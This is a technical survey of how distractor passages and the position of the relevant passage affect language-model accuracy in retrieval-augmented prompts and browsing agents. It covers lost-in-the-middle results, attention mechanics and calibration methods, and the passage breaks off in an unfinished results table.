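# Distractor and position effects when many retrieved documents share one context window

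## How retrieved documents enter a context window and how their effect is measured

Language models often answer questions using documents that a search system has placed in their context window. Even when the answer is in those documents, accuracy can fall if irrelevant documents surround the useful one (a distractor effect) and can change if the same documents appear in a different order (a position effect). Both effects matter whether a system answers a customer from five help pages or spends a hundred steps browsing the web for an obscure fact. Much of the evidence comes from static tests, in which a researcher puts all the documents into one prompt and then varies them. It is less clear how far those results apply to agents that gather documents for themselves.

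### One prompt, five passages

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A common rule of thumb for English is four characters per token. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. The instructions, documents, question and answer in progress all have to fit inside it.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means answering a question from passages that a search system has fetched and placed in the prompt. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term with a two-part system. A retriever compared the question with 21 million 100-word chunks of Wikipedia, and a generator wrote the answer from the best matches. The generator read each chunk separately, alongside the question, and the system then combined the resulting probabilities,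 giving more weight to chunks the retriever had scored higher. Systems now usually use a cruder method, pasting all the retrieved passages into one prompt, one after another, so one passage can interfere with how the model reads the next.

Here is a small prompt of that kind, about two fictional lighthouses:

> Answer the question from these documents. Some may be irrelevant.
>
> Document 1: The lighthouse at Tarn Ness is 31 metres tall, and its keepers lived in the cottage beside it.
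>
> Document 2: Keepers first lit the lamp at Skarra Point, twelve kilometres north of Tarn Ness, in 1871.
>
> Document 3: Keepers first lit the lamp at Tarn Ness in October 1884.
>
> Document 4: Keepers first lit the lamp at Tarn Ness in October 1894.
>
> Document 5: Sourdough rises more slowly in a cold kitchen.
>
> Question: In which year did the lighthouse at Tarn Ness begin to shine?

If 1884 is the right year, Document 3 is the gold passage, the one that contains the answer, and the other four are distractors. Document 5 is a random passage, unrelated to the question. Documents 1 and 2 are hard distractors, which are on the topic but lack the answer. Document 2 is probably more likely to mislead, since it gives a wrong year in almost the right words, while Document 1 gives no year. Document 4 is a near-duplicate of the gold passage, identical except for one digit, and a reader can't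 tell from the text which of the two is correct. A copy of Document 3 that kept the year 1884 would also be a near-duplicate, but it would only take up space.

Experimenters sort thousands of passages into these classes, mostly automatically. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) count a passage as distracting if their retriever ranks it highly and it does not contain the correct answer. Their example is a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse, for which the retriever might return a passage about the horse of his first wife, Joséphine. They draw their random passages from the 21 million in their collection. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) also use the retriever's highest-ranked passages that contain none of the listed answers. They note that some of their questions are ambiguous, so a few distractors may contain a reasonable answer,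 but they found similar results on the unambiguous questions alone.

String matching can also mislabel a gold passage as a distractor. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a question that asks how many publications an author has, with the answer 7. The author's homepage lists all seven, so it answers the question even if the digit never appears there. Human annotators can label that page as gold, but a string match would have counted it as a hard distractor. The term "hard distractor" therefore means slightly different things in different studies.

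### Attention weights sum to one

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, proposed for translation. The part that matters here is attention, the operation by which a model draws on earlier text while it processes a given token. The model computes a query vector *q* for the current token and a key vector *k* for every token up to that point. The closer the match between the query and a key, the higher the score *s* of the token with that key. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

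$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(s_t)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(s_{t'})}, \qquad s_t = \frac{q \cdot k_t}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here *d* is the length of the vectors, and the sum in the denominator runs over all available tokens. Each token also has a value vector, and the output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its token's weight. A model does this many times in parallel, in units called attention heads, and repeats it layer after layer, so no single set of weights describes which tokens the model as a whole uses.

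The weights share a denominator and sum to one, so a passage can gain weight only if others lose it. Suppose one token of the gold passage scores 5 and every other token scores 0. Since exp(5) is about 148, the gold token's weight among *n* others is about 148/(148 + *n*), or 0.60 among 100 tokens, 0.13 among 1,000 and 0.0015 among 100,000. To keep half the weight, it would need a score equal to the natural logarithm of *n*, which is 4.6 for 100 tokens and 11.5 for 100,000. A token that scores 4 adds as much to the denominator as about 55 tokens that score 0, so a few hard distractors, which use nearly the right words, can take as much weight as a long stretch of unrelated text.

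*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes this as a budget of one shared by more and more positions, and distinguishes it from the computing time of long inputs, which grows with the square of their length. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the sharing directly in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to name the relevant ("gold") document in a collection held entirely in its context, then enlarged the collection to 10,000 documents, about a million tokens. In one of the later layers, the gold document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as other documents took its place, while the overall size of the output barely changed. The model had trained on only 256 documents at a time, so some of the drop may come from input lengths it had not seen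 in training. Individual attention heads also still ranked the gold document first more often than the model named it.

Attention weights on the text can sum to less than one in some models. Gollapudi and colleagues point to OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which have an extra term that absorbs unused weight. Adding text still increases the denominator in these models.

The formula does not depend on order, so shuffling the passages would leave every weight unchanged if the keys stayed the same. Vaswani and colleagues account for order separately, by adding a signal for position to each token. In the decoder, the half of their design that writes the output, they also block each token from drawing on later ones. Most current language models consist of a decoder alone and process their prompts under the same restriction, so in the lighthouse prompt Document 3 can draw on Document 2 but not the reverse.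 The question comes at the end and can draw on all five documents.

### Recall, precision and two reference scores

Recall is the share of the relevant documents in a collection that a search returns. Precision is the share of the returned documents that are relevant. The search behind the lighthouse prompt returned five passages, one of which had the right year, so its precision was one fifth. If the collection held two such passages, its recall would be one half.

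Retrieving more documents never lowers recall, but it usually lowers precision. Chen and colleagues gave the full text of difficult questions to the retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Its top five results included 14.5% of the documents needed as evidence, its top 100 included 47.7%, and its top 1,000 included 76.7%. Each question had 6.1 such documents on average, so precision was roughly 18%, 3% and 0.5%. A model that received the top 1,000 results would have nearly five useful documents and about 995 distractors. Whether the added recall is worth having depends on how much harm those distractors do.

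To see that harm, an experimenter needs to know how the model does with no help and how it does with nothing in its way. The closed-book score is its accuracy with no documents at all, when it can rely only on what it learned in training. The oracle score is its accuracy with the gold passage alone. Liu and colleagues report both for models of 2023, on 2,655 questions that people had once typed into Google:

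| Model | Closed-book | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 88.3% |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3% | 76.1% |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 35.0% | 83.4% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 81.9% |

When the gold passage is in the prompt but accuracy is below the oracle score, the gap is the combined effect of distractors, position and length. When accuracy is below the closed-book score, the model would have done better without any documents. This happened in GPT-3.5-Turbo's worst results, when the gold passage was deep inside a prompt of 20 or 30 documents. A high closed-book score can also hide part of a distractor or position effect. GPT-3.5-Turbo could answer more than half the questions closed-book, so it could get those right without using the documents.

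Liu and colleagues count a reply as correct if it contains one of the reference answers. Cuconasu and colleagues score replies the same way and acknowledge that this method handles dates and rewordings badly. This weakness adds some noise to all these figures, including the oracle scores.

Once the two reference scores are known, a static test is simple to run. Liu and colleagues used prompts of 10, 20 and 30 passages. They moved the gold passage by reordering the documents, which leaves the content and length unchanged, and they lengthened the prompt by adding distractors. Adding distractors is a less clean change because it alters the number of documents, the share that are irrelevant and the total length all at once. The prompts were also short by present standards, since thirty passages of at most 100 tokens come to no more than 3,000 tokens.

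### Agents that collect their own documents

A browsing agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. At each step it writes some reasoning and calls a tool, which returns an observation, such as a list of search results or the text of a page. The agent adds all of this to its context before the next step. The trajectory is the full record of reasoning, tool calls and observations for one question.

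Search tools differ from study to study, so opening a page may add many thousands of tokens to an agent's context in one study and far fewer in another. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, give their agents one tool that returns links with short abstracts, one that opens a page or a range of lines in it, and one that finds an exact phrase. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, use a search tool that returns ten results for each query and a "visit" tool for pages. On the live web, the visit tool passes the page to a smaller model, and the agent receives only a summary of what is relevant to its goal.

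Under any of these arrangements, the context grows at every step unless something removes text. Zhang and colleagues found that observations made up over 85% of the tokens by the end of a run, averaged over Qwen models of 4 to 35 billion parameters. Unlike in a static prompt, the agent's own reasoning and failed queries lie between the documents, the pages appear in the order of the search, and the same page can appear first as a snippet and later in full.

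Studies of such agents repeatedly use four sets of test questions. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are short and easy to check but hard to find on the web. BrowseComp-Plus keeps 830 of them and replaces the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, in which annotators have marked the evidence. xbench-DeepSearch tests how well an agent can search the live web. GAIA contains questions meant for general-purpose AI assistants, and Zhang and colleagues run it with live web search.

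As a rough illustration, an agent that opens 300 pages of 3,000 tokens each collects 900,000 tokens. Of the open models that Xia and colleagues studied in 2026, GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0 and MiniMax-M2.5 have windows of about 200,000 tokens, and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has one of 256,000. The smaller windows hold about 66 such pages and the larger one 85, before counting any reasoning. Whole pages are also often longer than 3,000 tokens. Documents in BrowseComp-Plus average 32,296 characters, or about 8,000 tokens at roughly four characters per token, so 25 to 32 of them would fill these windows. A window of a million tokens would hold all 300 of the shorter pages but only about 124 of the longer ones.

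Most runs in published tests are much shorter than that. Chen and colleagues cut each search result to its first 512 tokens and returned five per search. GPT-5 with their strongest retriever made about 22 searches per question, so its search results came to 56,000 tokens at most. Xia and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 averaged 12 to 28 tool calls per question without trimming the context, but they note that complex questions can require hundreds. A run with hundreds of calls usually needs context management, which means removing, shortening or moving parts of the trajectory before the model reads it again.

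## Accuracy by position of the relevant passage

If a model used every part of its prompt equally well, moving the gold passage would not change its accuracy. Liu and colleagues propose that any claim that a model can use a long input should therefore be tested by comparing its accuracy at the best and worst positions, which should be nearly the same. In their own experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between the two. Some newer models score perfectly on simple versions of the test. On harder versions, position still affects accuracy, but the weakest position is now often the beginning of the prompt rather than the middle.

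### One gold passage among twenty

Liu and colleagues used prompts of 10, 20 and 30 passages. They kept the distractors in the order ranked by their retriever, Contriever, with the most relevant first, and moved the gold passage among them. The prompts averaged about 1,500, 2,900 and 4,400 tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The 30-passage prompts were much longer than the 3,000 tokens expected from 30 passages of 100 tokens, partly because they also contained titles and instructions.

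With 20 documents, accuracy depended on the place of the gold passage as follows:

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 22.0 points |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 16.1 points |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 4.5 points |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 4.2 points |

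GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores form the U-shaped curve that gave "lost in the middle" its name. The curve is lopsided, since most of the drop in accuracy comes between the first and fifth positions, and accuracy at the last position recovers less than half of the drop. LongChat did well only when the relevant passage was at the start. Accuracy varied only slightly with position for MPT and Claude-1.3. With 2,655 questions, chance can shift a score by about two points either way, so the gap between these two models' best and worst positions is probably real, but the order of the positions in between means little.

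With 19 distractors and the gold passage in its best position, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 12.5 points below its oracle score and Claude-1.3 scored 16.0 points below. Moving the gold passage to its worst position lowered their scores by another 22.0 and 4.2 points, respectively. Position therefore accounted for most of GPT-3.5-Turbo's total drop and about a fifth of Claude-1.3's.

The position of the relevant passage affected GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy more in longer prompts. The gap between the best and worst positions was 15.6 points with 10 documents and 22.9 points with 30. With 30 documents, accuracy was 73.4% when the passage came first and 50.5% when it came tenth, and it exceeded the model's closed-book score of 56% only when the passage was first or last. Average accuracy across the seven positions tested was 57.2%, so someone who could not control the order of the documents would have gained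 about one point by including them.

A larger context window made almost no difference to accuracy. On the 20-document prompts, the 4,000- and 16,000-token versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored within 0.3 points of each other at every position. The 8,000- and 100,000-token versions of Claude-1.3 also scored almost the same.

Liu and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the U-shaped accuracy curve. To test whether models neglect later passages because they have learned that search results come in order of relevance, the researchers shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly when the relevant passage was at the very beginning and rose slightly when it was elsewhere, but the curve remained U-shaped. It also kept this shape when they replaced the retrieved distractors with random Wikipedia passages, which raised accuracy overall.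 GPT-4 scored higher than any other model on a sample of 500 questions but had the same U-shaped curve.

The shape of the accuracy curve depended on the model. Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters did best only when the relevant passage was near the end, while the 13 and 70 billion parameter versions had U-shaped curves. Flan-UL2 has an encoder, which lets each token draw on later text as well as earlier text. Its accuracy at the best and worst positions differed by only 1.9 points on prompts within the 2,048-token length used in its training, but accuracy dipped in the middle on longer ones. The next section covers how the workings of the transformer cause these differences.

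### Looking up an exact match

Liu and colleagues tested whether models could find text at all, using a task that, unlike question answering, requires almost no understanding. They gave each model a list of 75, 140 or 300 key-value pairs, in which every key and value was a long random string of letters and digits, and asked for the value paired with a given key. The 300-pair lists were about 15,000 tokens long for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

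Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct again did worst when the pair was in the middle, and the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy at its worst position in a list of 300 pairs. When the key was at the start of a 140-pair list, LongChat tended to write code for retrieving the value instead of giving the value.

Repeating the key before the list nearly eliminated these failures. In the original prompt, the key came only after the list, so a model that draws only on earlier text had to process all the pairs without knowing which one mattered. With the key in both places, every model was nearly perfect, and GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) answered all the 300-pair prompts correctly. For questions about documents, the same change helped slightly when the gold passage was at the very beginning and hurt slightly otherwise.

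Claude-1.3 could find one random string among 300 in the lookup task, but when answering questions with 20 documents, it scored at least 16 points below its oracle score wherever the gold passage was. In the lookup task, a key matches exactly one entry. In question answering, a retriever chose the other 19 passages, so they all resemble the question to some degree. A perfect lookup score is therefore weak evidence that a model will use a passage well when the other passages also look relevant.

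### Fifty search results instead of twenty

Each of these prompts contained exactly one document with the answer. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues used the documents Contriever retrieved for each question, so a prompt could contain several useful passages or none. They increased the number of retrieved documents and compared Contriever's recall with the models' accuracy.

Retriever recall kept rising long after the models' accuracy had levelled off. Going from 20 documents to 50 added about 1.5 points of accuracy for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Claude-1.3, while making the prompt roughly two and a half times as long. Position may explain some of this, because a passage that the retriever ranks thirtieth lands well inside the prompt. But the added documents also brought more distractors and more text, and the models could probably already answer some of the newly covered questions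 from memory. The experiment does not separate these causes.

Liu and colleagues suggested moving relevant documents closer to the start of the prompt, or sending fewer documents. The first suggestion suits a model that, like GPT-3.5-Turbo, is most accurate when the relevant passage is near the start, but it would be poor advice for one that is most accurate when the passage is near the end.

### Questions that need several passages

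Many questions have no single gold passage. In the lighthouse prompt, for example, a reader has to combine Documents 2 and 3 to say whether the lamp at Tarn Ness or the one at Skarra Point is older. Researchers call such questions multi-hop, and each document needed is one hop.

Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, placed two, three or four gold passages among 20 documents, sometimes next to each other and sometimes with distractors between them. Their questions came from three existing collections, including HotpotQA and the harder MuSiQue. These are the results for two-hop questions and two older models:

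| Places of the two gold passages | GPT-3.5-Turbo, HotpotQA | MPT-7B, HotpotQA | GPT-3.5-Turbo, MuSiQue | MPT-7B, MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 76.7% | 51.9% | 56.2% | 30.4% |
| 1 and 5 | 73.8% | 41.6% | 53.8% | 24.9% |
| 5 and 6 | 71.1% | 45.1% | 43.5% | 18.9% |
| 5 and 10 | 70.0% | 38.5% | 40.9% | 20.9% |
| 10 and 11 | 71.4% | 46.5% | 41.2% | 20.8% |
| 10 and 15 | 70.2% | 41.5% | 38.2% | 22.2% |
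| 19 and 20 | 73.9% | 53.2% | 52.7% | 36.4% |

Accuracy dips in the middle in all four columns. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, moving an adjacent pair from the start to the middle lowered accuracy by about 15 points on MuSiQue and 5 or 6 on HotpotQA. The model could answer 41% of HotpotQA questions without any documents but only 14% of MuSiQue questions, which may be why position mattered less on HotpotQA.

Baker and colleagues conclude that accuracy also falls as the gold passages move apart. Averages over all their arrangements support this, but two of the five adjacent pairs were at the edges of the prompt, where accuracy is high regardless of distance. A fairer comparison keeps one passage in place away from the edges and moves its partner, for example from positions 5 and 6 to 5 and 10, or from 10 and 11 to 10 and 15. On HotpotQA, moving the partner away lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points for MPT-7B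 and about 1 point for GPT-3.5-Turbo. On MuSiQue, GPT-3.5-Turbo fell about 3 points, while MPT-7B gained 1 or 2. MuSiQue had only 1,209 questions across two, three and four hops, so chance could account for changes of that size. Distance between passages seems to affect accuracy, but less reliably than closeness to an edge.

On some questions, the placement of the gold passages hardly affected accuracy. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored between 88.7% and 91.3% across placements on the four-hop questions of 2WikiMultihopQA, the third collection.

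Baker and colleagues also tried asking the models to reason step by step. This raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's two-hop MuSiQue scores but left a gap of 14 points between the start and the middle. Replacing each document with a short summary reduced the differences between positions, but it did so by lowering scores. GPT-3.5-Turbo's best result with summaries was 41.1%, no better than its result with full passages in positions 10 and 11.

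### From the middle to the beginning

By 2024 many models accepted 128,000 tokens, and developers commonly tested them by hiding one sentence (the "needle") in a long text made of unrelated essays. The position effect has largely disappeared on this test. Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) compared 59 long-context models in *HELMET* and found that most scored either perfectly or close to zero. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B found the needle every time at every length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, so their accuracy did not vary with its position.

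The same two models did less well with retrieved documents. Yen and colleagues filled prompts with Wikipedia passages that a retriever had ranked highly but that lacked the answer. For three of their four question sets, they inserted the gold passage at six evenly spaced depths. A 128,000-token prompt holds roughly 750 passages. GPT-4o's average over all four sets fell from 73.9% with the shortest prompts to 70.2% with the longest, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 74.0% to 56.2%. These averages combine all depths, so they don't separate the effect of position from that of length. When Yen and colleagues compared depths, they found that models tended to do best with text near the end of the prompt, and often did better with the gold passage in the middle than at the start.

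That is a different curve from GPT-3.5-Turbo's, whose best place by far was the beginning. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, offer a way to fit the two together. They argue that what matters is the share of the context window that the input fills, not its length in tokens:

$$L_{\text{rel}} = \frac{L_{\text{input}}}{L_{\text{max}}}$$

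Here *L*<sub>input</sub> is the length of the input and *L*<sub>max</sub> is the size of the window. An input of 6,000 tokens fills three quarters of an 8,000-token window but less than a twentieth of a 128,000-token window.

One study tested six open models with context windows of 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000 tokens, using inputs that filled between 6% and 100% of each window. The relevant text was a short story containing a few facts, such as that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. The story came first, in the middle or last, and irrelevant text filled the rest of the input. One question asked for a stated fact (is Julie younger than Julian?), and another required combining two facts (is Samantha younger than Julian?).

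To measure the curve, they compared accuracy at the first, middle and last positions, here *F*, *M* and *L*:

$$\text{primacy} = F - M, \qquad \text{recency} = L - M$$

Primacy is the accuracy with the relevant passage in first place minus the accuracy with it in the middle, and recency is the same difference for last place. The strength of the dip is the sum of the two if both are positive, and zero otherwise. With tenth place as the middle, GPT-3.5-Turbo's 20-document curve has a primacy of 22.0 points and a recency of 9.4, so its dip is 31.4 points. LongChat's dip is zero because its score in last place was slightly below its score in tenth.

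Averaged over models and tasks, the dip in accuracy for passages in the middle was largest when the input filled up to half the window. It peaked at about 38% for questions about a stated fact and 25% for questions that combined facts. As the input grew past half the window, the dip shrank quickly. Accuracy for passages at the end held up, while accuracy for those at the beginning fell to the level of the middle or below it. When the input filled the whole window, Llama-3-70B did best with the relevant text last, next best with it in the middle and worst with it first.

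The test questions were artificial, and a model could answer half of them correctly by guessing. But Veseli and colleagues found the same trends with 100 questions about obscure facts, in which one Wikipedia page contained the answer and irrelevant pages filled the rest of the context. The models had to write out the answer, so guessing would not have helped much.

Most of the position effect seems to come from whether the model finds the relevant text. Qwen2.5-32B answered 82% of the combining questions correctly when it had got the matching stated fact right, and 38% when it had not. When a model got the fact right, its accuracy on the combining question varied much less with position, and hardly at all for Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.3-70B.

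The share of the window that the input fills explains why earlier studies disagreed. Studies with inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens found a dip in the middle, while at least one benchmark with inputs of around 100,000 tokens did not. But this explanation does not fit the original experiment well. Twenty documents filled about 72% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's smaller window and 18% of its larger one, yet the two accuracy curves were almost identical and both peaked at the beginning. A commercial model's advertised limit may be a poor guide to the lengths on which it was trained. The halfway mark still looks more like a tendency of the open models in this study than a rule for predicting where another model will be least accurate.

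Models that read images as well as text differ in which end of the context gives the best accuracy. *MMLongBench* (2025) tested six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that many models were less accurate when the relevant passage was in the middle. At the full length, some models did well at only one end. On one task, InternVL3-8B did best with the passage at the very beginning, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did best with it at the very end. *Who is in the Spotlight* (2025) reports smaller differences. In four sets of results for text evidence, accuracy was 2 to 6 points lower with the evidence in the middle than at the beginning, and only 1 or 2 points higher at the end than in the middle.

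More recent work also found a strong preference for the end of the retrieved text, although in small, specialised models. *The Cost of Context* (2026) compared the wording of answers from two medical image-and-text models, MedGemma-4B and CheXagent-8B, with successive segments of the retrieved text. The answers overlapped most with the final segment and very little with the beginning or middle. Accuracy was also highest and most consistent when the correct information appeared only in the final segment. Models of 4 and 8 billion parameters are a poor guide to the largest systems of 2026, which none of these studies tested.

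Nearly all these experiments also control which passages surround the relevant one. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) find that position has only a marginal effect when the passages come straight from a search system, because favourable positions increase the influence of misleading passages as well as useful ones.

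## Why position matters inside a transformer, and what correcting it achieves

Most operations in a transformer treat a passage the same way wherever it appears. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) traces the exceptions to two parts of the attention calculation: the causal mask, which stops each token from attending to later ones, and the position encoding, which marks each token's place. Other researchers point to heavy attention on the first few tokens and to patterns in the training data. Corrections for these causes can raise accuracy for passages in the middle of the context, sometimes by 15 points, but the gains vary widely and some models get worse.

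### The causal mask and the residual path

The causal mask favours early tokens because their content reaches the end of the prompt by more routes. Suppose that each of three tokens divides its attention equally between itself and all the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token contains a third of each. In the second layer it averages the new versions of all three tokens. The first token's content is in every one of them, while the third token's is in only one. Further layers widen the gap:

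| Arrangement | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers, attention only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Four layers, attention only | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Four layers, each keeping three quarters of a token's previous content | 31% | 21% | 48% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that the first token's share of influence approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, regardless of the text's content. Their proof covers attention-only networks with one head per layer and bounded weights. It relies on softmax never giving an available token an attention weight of exactly zero, so information from the first token can always reach later tokens.

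In the lighthouse prompt, the first token belongs to the instructions, so this theorem does not by itself imply an advantage for Document 1. But the proof also sets an upper limit on every other token's share, and that limit falls faster with depth for later tokens. Wu and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks to find a matching item among eight, with the match equally likely in every position. The networks were still biased towards early items, and the bias was stronger in deeper networks.

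Full-sized language models have residual connections, which add each layer's output to a token's existing vector (its hidden state) instead of replacing it. The last tokens therefore keep much of their own content, and the model does not collapse onto the first token. The bottom row of the table includes this effect, using invented proportions, and gives a U shape.

In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) derived this shape for untrained models with random weights. The derivation assumes that every token spreads its attention evenly, and it omits the feed-forward and normalisation steps. Chowdhury then measured each token's influence (how strongly the output responds to a small change in that token) in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with 2,048 tokens of input. The predicted ranking of positions matched the measured one almost perfectly (correlation 0.99). The most influential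 tokens had roughly 100 times the influence of the least influential ones. After pretraining the ratio was about 1,000, so ordinary training had not removed the dip in the middle.

In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) let the balance between old content and new attention vary by layer, and measured it in ten trained models of 3 to 176 billion parameters. Their theory assumes that later tokens attend toward later positions, which was very nearly true of the models they checked. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the predicted influence would have to move by an average of 9% of the prompt's length to match the measured profile, compared with 62% for a prediction that ignores residual connections. The main tests used prompts of only 256 tokens.

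Both results concern influence rather than accuracy. Chowdhury does not claim that influence measures accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection between the two to future work.

It is also unclear whether depth strengthens the preference for early tokens in trained models. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) measured how much each input position contributes to predicting the next word at each layer. The preference for recent tokens grew steadily with depth, while the slight preference for early ones faded. This is the opposite of the trend in Wu and colleagues' attention-only networks, and residual connections may explain the difference.

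### Position encodings that favour nearby tokens

Position encodings generally strengthen attention to nearby tokens. ALiBi lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance, so the score for a token 100 places back drops by 100 times a fixed slope *m*. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, which makes the score depend on the distance between them. Wu and colleagues show that RoPE also favours nearby tokens if a model relies on the slowest-rotating components, though much more weakly than ALiBi.

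Over many layers, this preference competes with the causal mask. In an attention-only network with ALiBi, Wu and colleagues find that the influence of a token *x* places back after *t* layers is roughly proportional to

$$\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-mx}$$

The first factor counts the routes through the layers and grows with distance, and the second is the accumulated penalty. Their product peaks at about *x* = *t*/(e<sup>*m*</sup> − 1). With 32 layers, the most influential token is about 304 places back for a slope of 0.1 and about 49 for a slope of 0.5. Since the formula ignores residual connections, it illustrates the trade-off but does not predict the best position in a real model.

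A preference for the end can exist without any position encoding. When Chowdhury removed RoPE from the untrained Qwen2 model, the influence curve barely changed. Random queries and keys have no preferred direction, so rotating them makes no difference on average. The encoding starts to matter once training gives them directions.

*How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) tested this in trained models by weakening the position term in selected attention heads of Llama and GPT-J. The models classified a text after reading labelled examples. With the weaker position term, accuracy varied less with the order of the examples on all five datasets for both models. The standard deviation of accuracy fell from 0.26 to 0.15 for Llama on one dataset, but only from 0.41 to 0.40 for GPT-J on another. Position encodings therefore explain part of the preference for recent text, at least for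 short examples.

### Attention sinks on the first tokens

The first few tokens of a prompt often receive a large share of the attention even when they carry little meaning, and are known as attention sinks. Wu and colleagues connect them to the attention mask because sinks form on tokens that every other token can attend to, directly or through intermediate tokens. If the mask lets every token attend to a whole prefix, sinks appear throughout the prefix and not only on its first token.

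Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, tested whether sinks cause the preference for early items. They disrupted the sinks in models they had trained to recall word lists. The preference for early items disappeared and the models became worse at recalling the whole list, but their recall of the most recent items did not change. Sinks seem to produce the advantage of early items in these models, but recall of anything far back also depends on them.

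### Training data that rewards the start and the end

The same experiments show how training can create the U-shaped curve. Salvatore and colleagues trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. When the task was to recall the whole list in any order, all the models were nearly perfect, although they tended to begin with the first items. When the task was to recall only the last one to seven items, they did better on the most recent ones. Training on both tasks together gave the GPT-2 models a U-shaped accuracy curve. Llama still recalled nearly everything, but it started its answers from either end of the list.

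The preference for early items also depended on the architecture. It appeared in a recurrent network, which processes the list in order, but not in T5, which has an encoder. This fits the small position effect in Flan-UL2, the encoder model that Liu and colleagues tested.

Wu and colleagues' small networks produced the U-shape only when the training answers were always in the first or last position. With a causal mask but no position encoding, the networks learned to favour the first position but not the last.

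These results are compatible with Chowdhury's finding that the U-shape exists before training. The GPT-2 models also had a causal mask and residual connections, but after training on whole-list recall they could use the middle of a 64-item list almost perfectly. A model with a built-in tendency toward the ends can therefore still learn to use the middle, at least at that length. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) proposes a theory consistent with both findings. In its idealised model of training, the training objective shifts sensitivity from some positions to others, while residual connections separately preserve sensitivity to the end.

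### Subtracting the position term from attention

A correction can work without settling where the bias comes from. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, start from the attention that each document receives as the model begins its answer, averaged over the document's tokens. They treat it as a sum:

$$\text{attention}(d, k) = \text{relevance}(d) + \text{bias}(k) + \text{noise}$$

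Here *d* is the document and *k* is its place in the prompt. If the sum is right, a place that receives more attention than another with one document should do so with any other document. This held for 83% of the pairs tested with the model Vicuna-7B. Likewise, a document that receives more attention than another in one place should do so in any other place, which held for 72%. Chance alone would give about half, so the sum is a fair, though inexact, approximation.

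To estimate the bias, Hsieh and colleagues put the same dummy document in each place and record the attention it receives. Its relevance is constant, so any differences come from the place. They then subtract the dummy's attention from that of the real document. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which Document B is the gold passage:

| | Document A, first | Document B, middle | Document C, last |
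|---|---|---|---|
| Observed attention | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Dummy's attention in the same place | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Difference (calibrated attention) | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Document B received the least attention but exceeded the dummy by the most. The method then applies softmax to the differences and divides the original total of 22 in proportion to the results. At a softmax temperature of 1, Document B's share is e³/(e + e³ + e), or 79%, so its attention rises from 6 to about 17. The dummy's own relevance adds the same constant to every difference, which doesn't change the softmax result. Hsieh and colleagues apply the change only in the last 16 of the model's 32 layers because changing early layers could make the output unstable. The calibration needs an extra run of the model for each place in the prompt.

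They tested two models with 7 billion parameters, Vicuna and Tulu. One set of questions was the one Liu and colleagues had used, Natural Questions. The other, SynthWiki, asks about fictional people, using pages written by GPT-4. With 20 documents, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model and questions | Gold passage 1st | 10th | 20th | Average |
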